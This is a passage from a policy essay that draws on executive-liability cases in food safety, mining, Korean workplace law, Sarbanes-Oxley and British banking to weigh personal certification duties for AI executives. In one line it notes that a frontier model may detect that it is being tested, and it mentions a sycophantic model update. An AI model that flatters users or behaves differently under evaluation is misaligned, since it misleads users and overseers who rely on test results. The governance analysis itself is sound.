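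The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It accepted that the law could punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". It reasoned that customers could not check the drugs themselves, while the people running the company could at least find out what the rules required. The majority also feared that companies would treat fines as a "license fee", much as Tsetis now says AI companies do. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal, and that the statute did not mention company officers.

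The better-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, inspectors spent 12 days at its Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating the food.

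Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld that conviction too. It held that executives in this industry must look for and correct violations, and set up measures to prevent them. Park could not defend himself by saying he had delegated sanitation, because mostly the same people handled it in Baltimore as in Philadelphia, and the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing.

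The Court left executives one important defence. Because the law "does not require that which is objectively impossible", an officer can argue that she was powerless to prevent the violation. If she produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power to prevent it. The Court observed that Park might have struggled to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but this did not mean he could do nothing about 16 warehouses.

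Three justices dissented. They agreed that an officer could be guilty of negligence, but thought the trial judge had in effect told the jury to convict Park if it found him responsible, without explaining what would make him responsible. A law that punished "the executive responsible" for an untested model would face the same objection.

Park could be guilty even if nobody fell ill, so this was conduct-based liability, the kind that looked cheapest in the worked example. But a total fine of $250 is very unlikely to have frightened the president of a national supermarket chain.

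### Executives who sold contaminated food

Prosecutors later used the doctrine to obtain prison sentences. In 2010, salmonella in eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible officers. The government conceded it had found no evidence that anyone at the company knew the eggs were contaminated when it sold them. But the company's own tests had repeatedly found salmonella in its barns, and the judge thought the DeCosters had done too little about it. In 2015 he sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

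The DeCosters were in a position like that of an AI executive who sees a worrying early result and does not order the follow-up test. But they had a clearer idea of what to do next, because a federal rule that took effect in July 2010, during the outbreak, required large producers to test their eggs if they found salmonella in a barn.

Stewart Parnell received a far longer sentence, but not under this doctrine. His company, Peanut Corporation of America, sold the peanut products behind a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that sickened more than 700 people and was linked to nine deaths. It had certified its products to customers as free of salmonella when tests had found the bacteria or nobody had run a test. In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of felonies including fraud and conspiracy, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew what he was doing.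 His case is a precedent for punishing an AI executive who lies about test results, but it is little help against one who honestly reports that her company tested very little.

The Blue Bell case shows how hard it is to prove that kind of knowledge. In 2015 health officials linked listeria in the Texas company's ice cream to ten illnesses, including three deaths. Blue Bell pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours and agreed to pay $19.35m. Prosecutors charged its former president, Paul Kruse, with felonies for allegedly hiding the contamination from customers, but in 2022 the jury could not reach a verdict. The following year he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and paid a $100,000 fine. The doctrine gave prosecutors a fallback when they could not prove fraud, but Kruse did not go to prison.

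A shareholder also sued Blue Bell's directors and officers, which led to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* on the duty of oversight. According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no procedure for hearing about such results. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. The court let the case proceed, and the defendants later settled for $60m, which went to the company. The ruling gives boards a strong reason to set up a reporting system but less reason to make sure it works well, since a poor system may still count as a good-faith effort.

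Prosecutors use the responsible officer doctrine rarely and unevenly. In 2011 a judge jailed four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, for five to nine months after the company tested a bone cement on patients without FDA approval. But two brothers got probation after their melons caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people the same year.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the doctrine makes food or medicine safer. This would be hard to measure because the doctrine has applied to the whole industry since 1943, leaving no obvious group of exempt companies for comparison. Food companies also face inspections, recalls and lawsuits, any of which might matter more to an executive than a very small chance of a few months in prison.

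### One year for a coal executive

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators concluded that methane had caught fire and set off coal dust, which the mine's owner, Massey Energy, should have controlled with crushed limestone. The danger was not new, and inspectors had found more than 500 violations at the mine in 2009 alone.

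Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, followed the mine closely, receiving production reports throughout the day. Prosecutors argued that he knew about the constant violations and preferred paying fines to hiring the extra miners needed to prevent them. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. The offence was only a misdemeanour, and in 2016 the judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year in prison, along with a $250,000 fine.

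Prosecutors did not charge Blankenship with causing the explosion or the deaths, so the jury never decided whether he had. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which accused him of lying to investors and regulators about Massey's safety record. Those charges were felonies, and under American law at the time they could have brought a much longer sentence than running a mine dangerously.

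Three of his subordinates went to prison for longer than he did, including the mine's superintendent, who got 21 months, and its security chief, who got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. But the case shows that prosecutors can convict the head of a large company if he takes a close interest in daily operations and leaves a record of it. Executives who know this might well choose to receive fewer reports.

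American coal mines became safer after the explosion, but there is little reason to credit the prosecution. Coal mining deaths fell from 48 in 2010 to 12 in 2015, and almost all of the 2015 deaths came before the verdict. In 2017, the year Blankenship left prison, 15 people died. The number of miners also fell over this period, regulators began surprise inspections of the worst mines, and companies had to disclose their violations to investors.

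### South Korea's law for chief executives

South Korea offers a better test because it introduced a new law on a known date and applied it to some employers before others. The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021; English translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute) makes a "responsible managing officer" criminally liable for serious accidents at work. This officer is the person who represents the business and has general control of it, or someone with corresponding authority over safety.

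The officer must set up and run a safety management system with enough staff and money. She must also act to prevent repeat accidents, carry out government orders to fix problems, and make sure the business can meet its other safety duties. Breaking these duties is a crime under the Act only if a serious accident results, so the liability is harm-based even though the duties concern management.

| Result of the breach | Maximum or minimum penalty for the officer | Maximum fine for the company |
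|---|---|---|
| At least one death | At least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1bn won (about $750,000), or both | 5bn won |
| Serious injuries to two or more people in one accident, or certain work-related diseases in three or more within a year | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100m won | 1bn won |

A company that took proper care to supervise its officer can avoid the fine. Victims can also claim up to five times their losses from the company if the officer acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

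The Act came into force in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees, and two years later for those with five to 49. Smaller businesses remain exempt. A separate chapter covers members of the public hurt by badly designed products, but it probably would not apply to an AI model running on a distant server, because the Act defines a product as "movable property".

*중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a Korean study of all 53 lower-court judgments under the Act up to July 2025, found that judges held chief executives who had the final say responsible. No court had accepted that a chief safety officer was responsible in her own right. This should reassure anyone who worries, after the cases of the Uber and SolarWinds security chiefs, that personal liability will always fall on middle managers.

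### The Aricell fire

The most important case under the Act began on June 24, 2024, when lithium batteries exploded at Aricell's factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The fire killed 23 workers, most of them Chinese. Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, had put his son in charge of operations.

Aricell had several warnings before the fire. Prosecutors found that batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and that another from the same production run as those in the fire had exploded two days before it, according to *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the final ruling. Aricell should have isolated and tested the remaining batteries, but staff moved them to the workshop and stacked them in bulk.

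A district court sentenced the father and son to 15 years each. The father's sentence was the heaviest since the Act took effect, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). An appeals court cut his sentence to four years and his son's to seven, partly because the bereaved families had accepted compensation. On October 20, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld both sentences and an 800m won fine on the company. The families protested outside the court and are considering a constitutional complaint, according to Lim's *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision to uphold Aricell CEO’s 4-year prison* (2026).

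The appeals court also threw out some of the charges. Partitions and a temporary wall had stood between the upstairs workshop and its exit, and rescuers found 21 of the dead in that area. But the judges read the regulations as requiring an emergency exit in each building, not on each floor, and found no clear legal standard for emergency passageways (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*). It would be similarly hard to convict an AI executive over an inadequate test if the law did not define an adequate one.

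The courts were stricter about risk assessments. Aricell's written rules for assessing risks did not specifically cover the danger of making lithium batteries, and the company had stopped carrying out the assessments by 2023. The Supreme Court held that such rules did not satisfy the Act. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend itself with a general safety policy if it had never tested for the particular danger its model posed.

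The Court also explained that the responsible officer is the person who in practice runs the whole business and has the last word on its organisation, staff and budget, whatever her title. A head of safety can take her place only with comparable authority, and even then the chief executive stays liable for decisions that only the chief executive can make. The chief executive in the Monday example would probably still be liable if she handed the sign-off to a deputy, because she would still control the release date and the testing budget.

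The Act may not have been needed to punish someone for the fire. The son got the longer sentence, and one of his main convictions was for professional negligence, which was a crime before the Act. The Act did make it easier to convict his father, who was less involved in the daily work.

### Whether deaths fell

The figures below come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) and cover fatal accidents that the labour ministry investigated in the first nine months of each year.

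| January to September | Deaths | The Act at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | Covers businesses with 50 or more employees |
| 2023 | 459 | No change |
| 2024 | 443 | Extended to businesses with five to 49 employees |
| 2025 | 457 | No change |
| 2026 | 366 | No change |

A supporter of the Act could point out that deaths fell by 28% in four years. That would be misleading, for several reasons.

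The ministry began compiling these figures in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so they include no earlier years for comparison. Older data show that work in South Korea was already becoming much safer. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6% a year without such a law. In the Act's second year, deaths fell by 7.1%, from 644 to 598, according to *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*. A rate and a count are not strictly comparable, but the earlier trend could explain a fall of this size.

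The amount of dangerous work also fell. BizHankook reports that builders started about 24% fewer projects in 2023 than in 2022, and a further 6% fewer in 2024. Construction is one of the deadliest industries in the country, so a slump in building saves lives even if the law has no effect.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the Act reduced deaths. If the threat of prison worked quickly, deaths should have fallen after the government extended it to hundreds of thousands of small businesses in 2024. They fell slightly that year, then rose by 3.2% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025). The sharp drop came in 2026, under the same law but with stricter government inspections. Construction accounted for about 60 of the 91 fewer deaths. Xinhua's report attributes the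 improvement to the inspections and to employers' own efforts, although luck could also explain part of a single good year.

There is little sign of an effect at large companies either. The Act covered the ten biggest builders from the start, and they had the most to lose from it. Yet deaths on their sites did not decline after 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies*.

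A fairer test compares businesses covered by the Act with exempt businesses. Park, Woo and Lee did this in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national statistics from 2017 to 2023. They took the change in injury and death rates at covered businesses and subtracted the change at exempt businesses over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a long-term improvement in safety. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease did fall in construction, but this may be either a real benefit or a chance result of testing several outcomes in several industries.

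This is the best evidence available, but it does not prove that the Act failed. It covers only the first two years of enforcement, when courts had barely begun to convict anyone. Small employers also knew that the law would soon apply to them. If they started improving safety early, the gap between them and larger employers would understate the Act's effect.

South Korea's National Assembly Research Service reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. It found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with five to 49 employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. That exception is odd because those workplaces were exempt from the law for two of the three years covered. They may have been preparing for it, but some other cause would explain the result at least as well.

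### Why the threat may have been weak

The Research Service blamed slow investigations and light sentences. Of the 1,252 cases under the Act that it examined, 73% were still unresolved. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases, and had suspended 85.7% of the prison sentences, meaning that defendants would go to prison only if they broke the law again. The average fine was 72.8 million won (roughly $55,000).

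Little had changed by 2026. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of that year, one went to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. The imprisonment of Aricell's chief executive, after 23 deaths, was therefore very unusual. In 2025, the justice ministry asked the Supreme Court's sentencing commission to draw up guidelines for these cases, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Requests Supreme Court to Establish Sentencing Guidelines*.

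So the Korean results are not a fair test of what would happen if executives expected to go to prison, but they do give some idea of what legislators can expect from such a law. Parliament can write a severe penalty into a statute, but judges decide whether to impose it, and they may be reluctant to jail someone who did not mean to hurt anybody. Becker raised this concern about severe punishments.

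Executives may also have too little influence over accidents for the Act to work as intended. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to argue that harsher liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends on how much control managers have over their workers. If a builder's chief executive buys harnesses and the workers don't wear them, harsher penalties for her will not help much. In this respect, personal liability may suit AI better than construction, since an AI company's chief executive can delay a release on her own authority.

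Executives who fear prosecution still need to know how to make their workplaces safer, and someone needs to check that they do it. Kim Sung-hee, a labour scholar at Korea University, told The Korea Times (2025) that without investment in safety equipment and staff, "tougher penalties alone cannot drive the practical changes needed on the ground". The newspaper also reported that South Korea had too few inspectors to monitor its many small workplaces.

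### Australia's duty without an accident

Under the model Work Health and Safety Act, which most of Australia adopted in 2012 and 2013, an "officer" must exercise due diligence to make sure that the business meets its safety duties. An officer can breach that duty even if nobody is hurt. Officers include directors and anyone else who takes part in decisions affecting the whole business or a large part of it. Western Australia adopted the model Act only in 2022, and Victoria has kept its own law.

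The Act defines due diligence as taking reasonable steps to do six things:

- keep up to date with health and safety matters
- understand the business's operations and their hazards
- provide suitable resources and procedures for reducing the risks
- make sure that information about hazards and incidents reaches the right people and gets a prompt response
- make sure that the business has procedures for meeting its legal duties, and uses them
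- check that the resources and procedures are really there and in use.

Much of this would apply easily to AI. To meet the duty, an officer of an AI company would have to know what her models could do, pay for enough testing, check that staff had run the tests and make sure that bad results reached her. She would not have to guarantee that a model was safe.

A court can convict an officer without convicting the company and without proof that anyone was injured. Penalties depend on how serious the breach was. The original model law allowed up to five years in prison for recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury, but only a fine for lesser breaches. Several states also ban insurance that pays safety fines, which closes one of the gaps that weaken American fines on executives.

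In practice, though, regulators rarely prosecute officers unless there has been an accident, and most of the officers they prosecute run small companies. The owner of a small workshop may have set up the dangerous machine himself, while a director of a large company can point to managers, audits and reports. That defence can succeed. In 2024 a New South Wales court acquitted Mitchell Doble, the director of a transport company, after a forklift accident, although the company was guilty. The judge accepted that he had exercised due diligence by relying on systems and qualified staff.

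There is little evidence that the duty saves lives. Marie Boland, who completed a government review of the model law in 2018, heard that the law had made boards take safety more seriously. This is encouraging, but people who sit on boards or advise them would probably say so whether or not it was true. Australia's rate of deaths at work has roughly halved since 2007, from about three per 100,000 workers to fewer than 1.5, but much of that fall came before the duty took effect. Victoria has a different law, but it also punishes officers for some safety failures, so the two laws are too similar for a comparison to reveal much.

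### How AI differs

The hazards in these industries were well understood long before Congress made anyone liable for them. People knew that rats contaminate food and that coal dust explodes. Acme's president could order his staff to clean the warehouse, and an inspector could tell whether they had done it. AI companies are still discovering what their models can do, sometimes after release. If a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody knew how to test for, the company's chief executive could fairly say that she had been powerless to prevent the harm. The doctrine would have more force against an executive who, like the DeCosters, ignored a danger that her staff had found.

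Food companies also have standard tests. Two competent laboratories that culture the same sample for salmonella will usually get the same answer. The result of testing a frontier model depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model and whether it detects the test. Parnell's false certificates were easy to explain to a jury because a product had either passed a test or not. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that a company committed a crime by describing an ambiguous result favourably.

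Researchers still cannot say whether the Korean Act saved any lives, even though they had hundreds of workplace deaths a year to study and could compare employers covered early with those covered later. A similar law for AI might aim to prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen once in 20 years, which is too rare for data on disasters to show whether the law had worked. Lawmakers would have to judge it by its effect on testing, for example by whether companies found more faults before release and how often they delayed a launch to fix them.

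Finally, the government inspects mines and food warehouses. Federal inspectors must examine every American underground coal mine at least four times a year, and Park was convicted on what FDA inspectors had seen. Inspections did not save the miners at Upper Big Branch, where guards warned crews underground whenever inspectors arrived, but they did produce records that helped to convict Blankenship. No American agency has a comparable power to enter an AI company and check its testing before a release. South Korea's inspectors have to cover a vast number of workplaces, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a modest team could examine every major release.

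## What changes when a named executive must sign for a risk?

Inspectors would have an easier job if a named executive at every AI company had to certify which tests the company had run before a release. The executive would sign a list of the tests and face a penalty for signing falsely. Executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and senior British bankers have had to answer for specific parts of their banks since 2016.

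### What American executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron, whose leaders said they had not known that the accounts were false. Section 302 of the Act makes a public company's chief executive and finance chief certify every quarterly and annual report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) fixes the wording, which they may not change even slightly. Each of them certifies that:

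- she has reviewed the report
- as far as she knows, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important, and it presents the company's finances fairly
- she and the other signatory are responsible for the company's reporting controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the two of them, and have recently evaluated whether they work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, involving managers or other staff with a significant role in them.

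The words "as far as she knows" protect an honest executive whose staff have deceived her. On their own, they would also protect an executive who deliberately avoided learning about problems. The statement about controls partly prevents this, because she must also sign that she set up a way to find out about them.

The SEC can take action over a false certificate, and investors may be able to sue. Section 906 requires a further certificate and adds criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an executive who signs knowing that the report breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a $1m fine. If she signs wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5m. But prosecutors must prove that she knew the report broke the rules, so an executive who signs carelessly commits no crime under this section.

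### Signatures all the way down

A chief executive cannot check a multinational's books herself, so she usually asks her staff to sign for their own parts first, in statements called sub-certifications. Compliance Week notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require them, but they have become routine. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies, 92% of which collect them every quarter. One in four collects them from more than 50 people.

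Many of the companies told EY that subcertifications had never, or only infrequently, identified a concern, and about a third had no formal way of investigating one. There may have been little to find, or people may sign because refusing would be awkward. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, complained that some executives think "a stack of subcertifications" is all they need before they sign.

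The signatures may even discourage whistleblowing. In an experiment, researchers asked people whether they would report a superior who had committed fraud. Participants felt less responsible for reporting it, and were less inclined to do so, if the superior had already signed a statement that there was no fraud.

Sub-certification might work better at an AI company, where the people who run the tests often know exactly what is unfinished. In the Monday example, the head of safety could refuse to certify that the safeguards had been checked. The chief executive could still overrule the head of safety, but could hardly claim later to have been unaware of the problem.

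### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

The first chief executive charged under the Act was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by $2.7bn. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, including five former finance chiefs who testified against him, according to PBS. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him of all 36 charges, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

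The verdict is weaker evidence against certification than it seems. The legal scholar John Coffee told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that false certification was only one of the 36 charges. If jurors doubted that Scrushy knew about the fraud, they had to acquit him of that charge too. A signature proves that an executive vouched for the numbers, but prosecutors still need other evidence that she knew they were false. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9bn.

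### Did the accounts become more accurate?

A month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of several hundred large companies to swear to their past accounts by August 14, 2002. If investors had learned anything from these statements, share prices should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that did not. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, studied 688 of these companies and found no reaction in either group. Haslem's explanation was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted by Florida State University, 2007).

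Other researchers disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that the shares of certifying companies did better than expected. Shares in 42 bank holding companies also beat expectations by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the day they certified, and the effect was related to how hard the banks were for outsiders to assess. A signed statement might therefore be more informative at an AI company, since outsiders know much less about its tests than about its revenue. But share prices show only whether investors learned something. A signature could make an executive check her accounts more carefully without affecting the price.

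A company can inflate its profit by changing its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. It can also change how it runs the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward. In a 2008 article in *The Accounting Review*, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation of estimates grew until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions increased.

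An executive who cuts research to hit a profit target can still honestly sign her report, because its figures are true. The AI equivalent would be a company that stopped exaggerating its test results but started choosing easier tests. However, the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened audits, and the scandals had frightened people, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the signatures.

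India offers a slightly cleaner comparison, because a 2013 law made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Before the law, the digits in annual profits suggested that companies were inflating them slightly to reach rounder numbers. Afterwards, this pattern was no longer significant in the annual figures, while the quarterly figures did not improve. This is encouraging, although the same law also changed how companies report and audit their accounts in other ways.

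Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a congressional committee that Sarbanes-Oxley had not materially reduced errors, since companies still often have to correct their published accounts, and that it may have led them to focus on form over substance. But stricter checking could lead to more corrections by catching more errors, even as the accounts got better.

### How Britain makes bankers responsible

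After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and insurers since the end of 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks, and the FCA oversees how they treat customers and markets.

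A bank that wants to appoint a senior manager must first confirm that she is fit for the job, and then get a regulator's approval. It must also write a statement of her responsibilities and keep a map showing who is responsible for what. Regulators require certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing, to have a named owner. A similar rule for AI would make Google DeepMind name a responsible executive instead of relying on its councils.

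Once in the job, she must take reasonable steps to make sure that her part of the bank is under control and follows the rules. She can delegate work, but she must take reasonable steps to delegate it properly. If something goes wrong, the regulator has to prove that she did not take those steps. Parliament originally planned to make executives prove that they had, but changed its mind before the rule took effect.

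A regulator can fine the executive, criticise her publicly or ban her from the industry. Banks must also hold back part of her bonus for some years, so they can cancel it if her work turns out badly. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

The "certification" in the regime's name refers to less senior staff whose work could do serious damage. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs, but they do not need the regulators' approval.

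### What the regulator found, and whom it punished

For its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority sent a survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams that ran it inside each firm.

These numbers are weak evidence, because banks were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, and the people who answered were in charge of carrying out those rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority itself advises caution. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms concerned.

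Half of the firms also said that the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, which is more believable because it was less flattering. People who want AI companies to slow down might welcome that effect, though some firms partly attributed it to uncertainty about what they had to document, which suggests that some of the extra caution went into paperwork.

The best independent evidence in the evaluation is a Banking Standards Board survey of bank employees. The share who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is a decent improvement, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

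Punishment has been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had investigated 26 individuals since January 2016, although most of the cases it had finished concerned older rules.

In the best-known case, both regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Both penalties were for things Staley did himself, and it is much harder to punish an executive for supervising other people badly.

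The government thinks the regime has raised standards but costs too much to run. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators began consulting on how to halve the burden. Under the proposals, regulators would approve fewer appointments in advance, and more flexible rules would replace the yearly certificates the law requires for less senior staff. The complaints are mostly about approvals and forms, and a law for a handful of AI companies could omit most of these and keep the duty to take reasonable steps.

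### A bank that went live before it was ready

The closest precedent for releasing an inadequately tested AI model is probably a failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a version of its own platform, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run.

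Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he became TSB's chief information officer. Under the senior managers regime he was responsible for TSB's dealings with SABIS, so his job included checking the work of a business he had recently led.

TSB planned to switch systems in November 2017. When testing fell behind, Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023). But almost a month before its board approved a new plan, the bank publicly promised to switch in early 2018. It then fell behind the new plan too. In January 2018 its risk team warned that an April switch would mean doing more of the work in parallel and departing from three principles the bank had adopted to keep the project safe. The regulator accepts that Abarca and TSB always meant to wait until the system was ready.

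TSB went ahead on the weekend of April 20 to 22, knowing it would be practically impossible to go back. The data moved across safely, but the new platform began failing almost immediately. Customers struggled to use the website, the app, the telephone service and all 550 branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million people, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

| Who paid | Amount |
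|---|---|
| TSB, in fines from both regulators | £48.65m, after a 30% discount for settling |
| TSB, in redress to customers | £32.7m |
| Abarca, in a fine from the PRA | £81,620, reduced from £116,600 for settling |

The TSB figures come from the Bank of England. Finextra reports that repairs and compensation cost the bank £366m and that its chief executive lost his job.

### The checks Abarca missed

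Before the switch, each member of TSB's executive committee had to sign a statement that their part of the bank was ready. Abarca's statement, dated April 17, had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed this to him. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

The confirmation was a letter that SABIS had sent 12 days earlier. SABIS admitted that some tests were unfinished, but felt comfortable that they would reveal no cause for concern. SABIS also mentioned assurances from three of its four most important suppliers, which it had requested only the day before. Nearly all of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished work.

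The Prudential Regulation Authority faulted Abarca for not making sure that he or his staff did the following:

- formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job, after problems with every service that TSB had moved early
- find out which tests and preparations SABIS and its main suppliers had completed, as opposed to expected to complete
- check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances and had firm control over their testing
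- consider whether SABIS could cope with the services that had yet to move
- ask SABIS for an updated letter before the board's decision on April 18, since the outstanding tests had finished the previous day.

The board received a 972-page memo, but SABIS's letter was not in it, so the directors had to take Abarca's word. A plain list of completed tests would have been more useful. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB, found in 2019 that the performance tests had covered only one of the bank's two data centres.

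Abarca did not lie, because SABIS really had confirmed that it would be ready. The regulator did not find that he was dishonest or even reckless. He would probably have committed no offence under a law like section 906, which punishes only people who know they are signing something false. The PRA could fine him because he also had a duty to take reasonable steps. In an AI law, that duty may matter more than a 20-year maximum sentence.

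The regulator set Abarca's fine at 15% of his yearly income of about £777,000, and a discount reduced it to less than six weeks' pay. The fine came five years after the failure, and the regulator decided it did not need to add anything for deterrence. TSB had hundreds of millions of pounds at stake and still switched too early, so the prospect of such a small fine is unlikely to have delayed the switch. But the case does not show how many other migrations bankers have postponed because of the regime, and Abarca did help to postpone this one once.

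### What could an AI executive truthfully certify?

TSB could have found out whether its platform would cope with the expected number of customers, because engineers know how to test for that. Nobody knows how to test whether a frontier model is safe, since tests cover only a tiny fraction of what users will ask. A chief executive required by law to certify that a model was safe would be signing something she could not know. She could add "as far as I know", but she could easily sign that about a model hardly anyone had tested.

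She can know what her company did. The table compares some statements that a law might ask her to sign.

| Statement | Could she know that it is true? | What could prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | No | Almost any serious harm, even after excellent testing |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Only as a judgement | Evidence that she did not believe it |
| We ran these tests on this version, with these results | Yes | Computer logs and testers' records |
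| We planned these other tests but did not finish them | Yes | The test plan |
| I have withheld no warning that I know of | Yes | Messages, minutes and witnesses |
| I have set up a way for warnings to reach me, and checked that it works | Yes | A warning that got stuck, and no record of the check |

An honest executive could sign a certificate made up of the last four rows. The certificate would have to name the model version because companies change their models late, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests. The last row, borrowed from Sarbanes-Oxley, serves the same purpose.

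Early drafts of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Such a certificate would have required somebody at OpenAI to write down the expert testers' doubts before the company released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI might have released it anyway, but its board could have asked why. A certificate would also settle disputes like the one over what Altman told directors in 2022 about safety approvals, because it would show what he had claimed. Without one, Florida has to reconstruct that conversation from records and witnesses.

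The law would have to define what counts as a warning. If any worry an employee had ever expressed counted, the chief executive would forward thousands of messages and nobody would read them. The definition could instead cover results that crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework, written objections from the staff who ran the tests, and requests for more time that the chief executive had refused. An outsider could check all of these fairly easily.

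The executive who signs should also have to say how she knows that what she is signing is true. The chief executive of an AI company relies on her head of safety, who relies on testers, some of whom work outside the company and depend on what it tells them. TSB had a similar chain of assurances, and Abarca's mistake was to pass one along without finding out what it was based on. A duty to take reasonable steps would require the executive to look at some of the underlying evidence herself or have someone independent do so.

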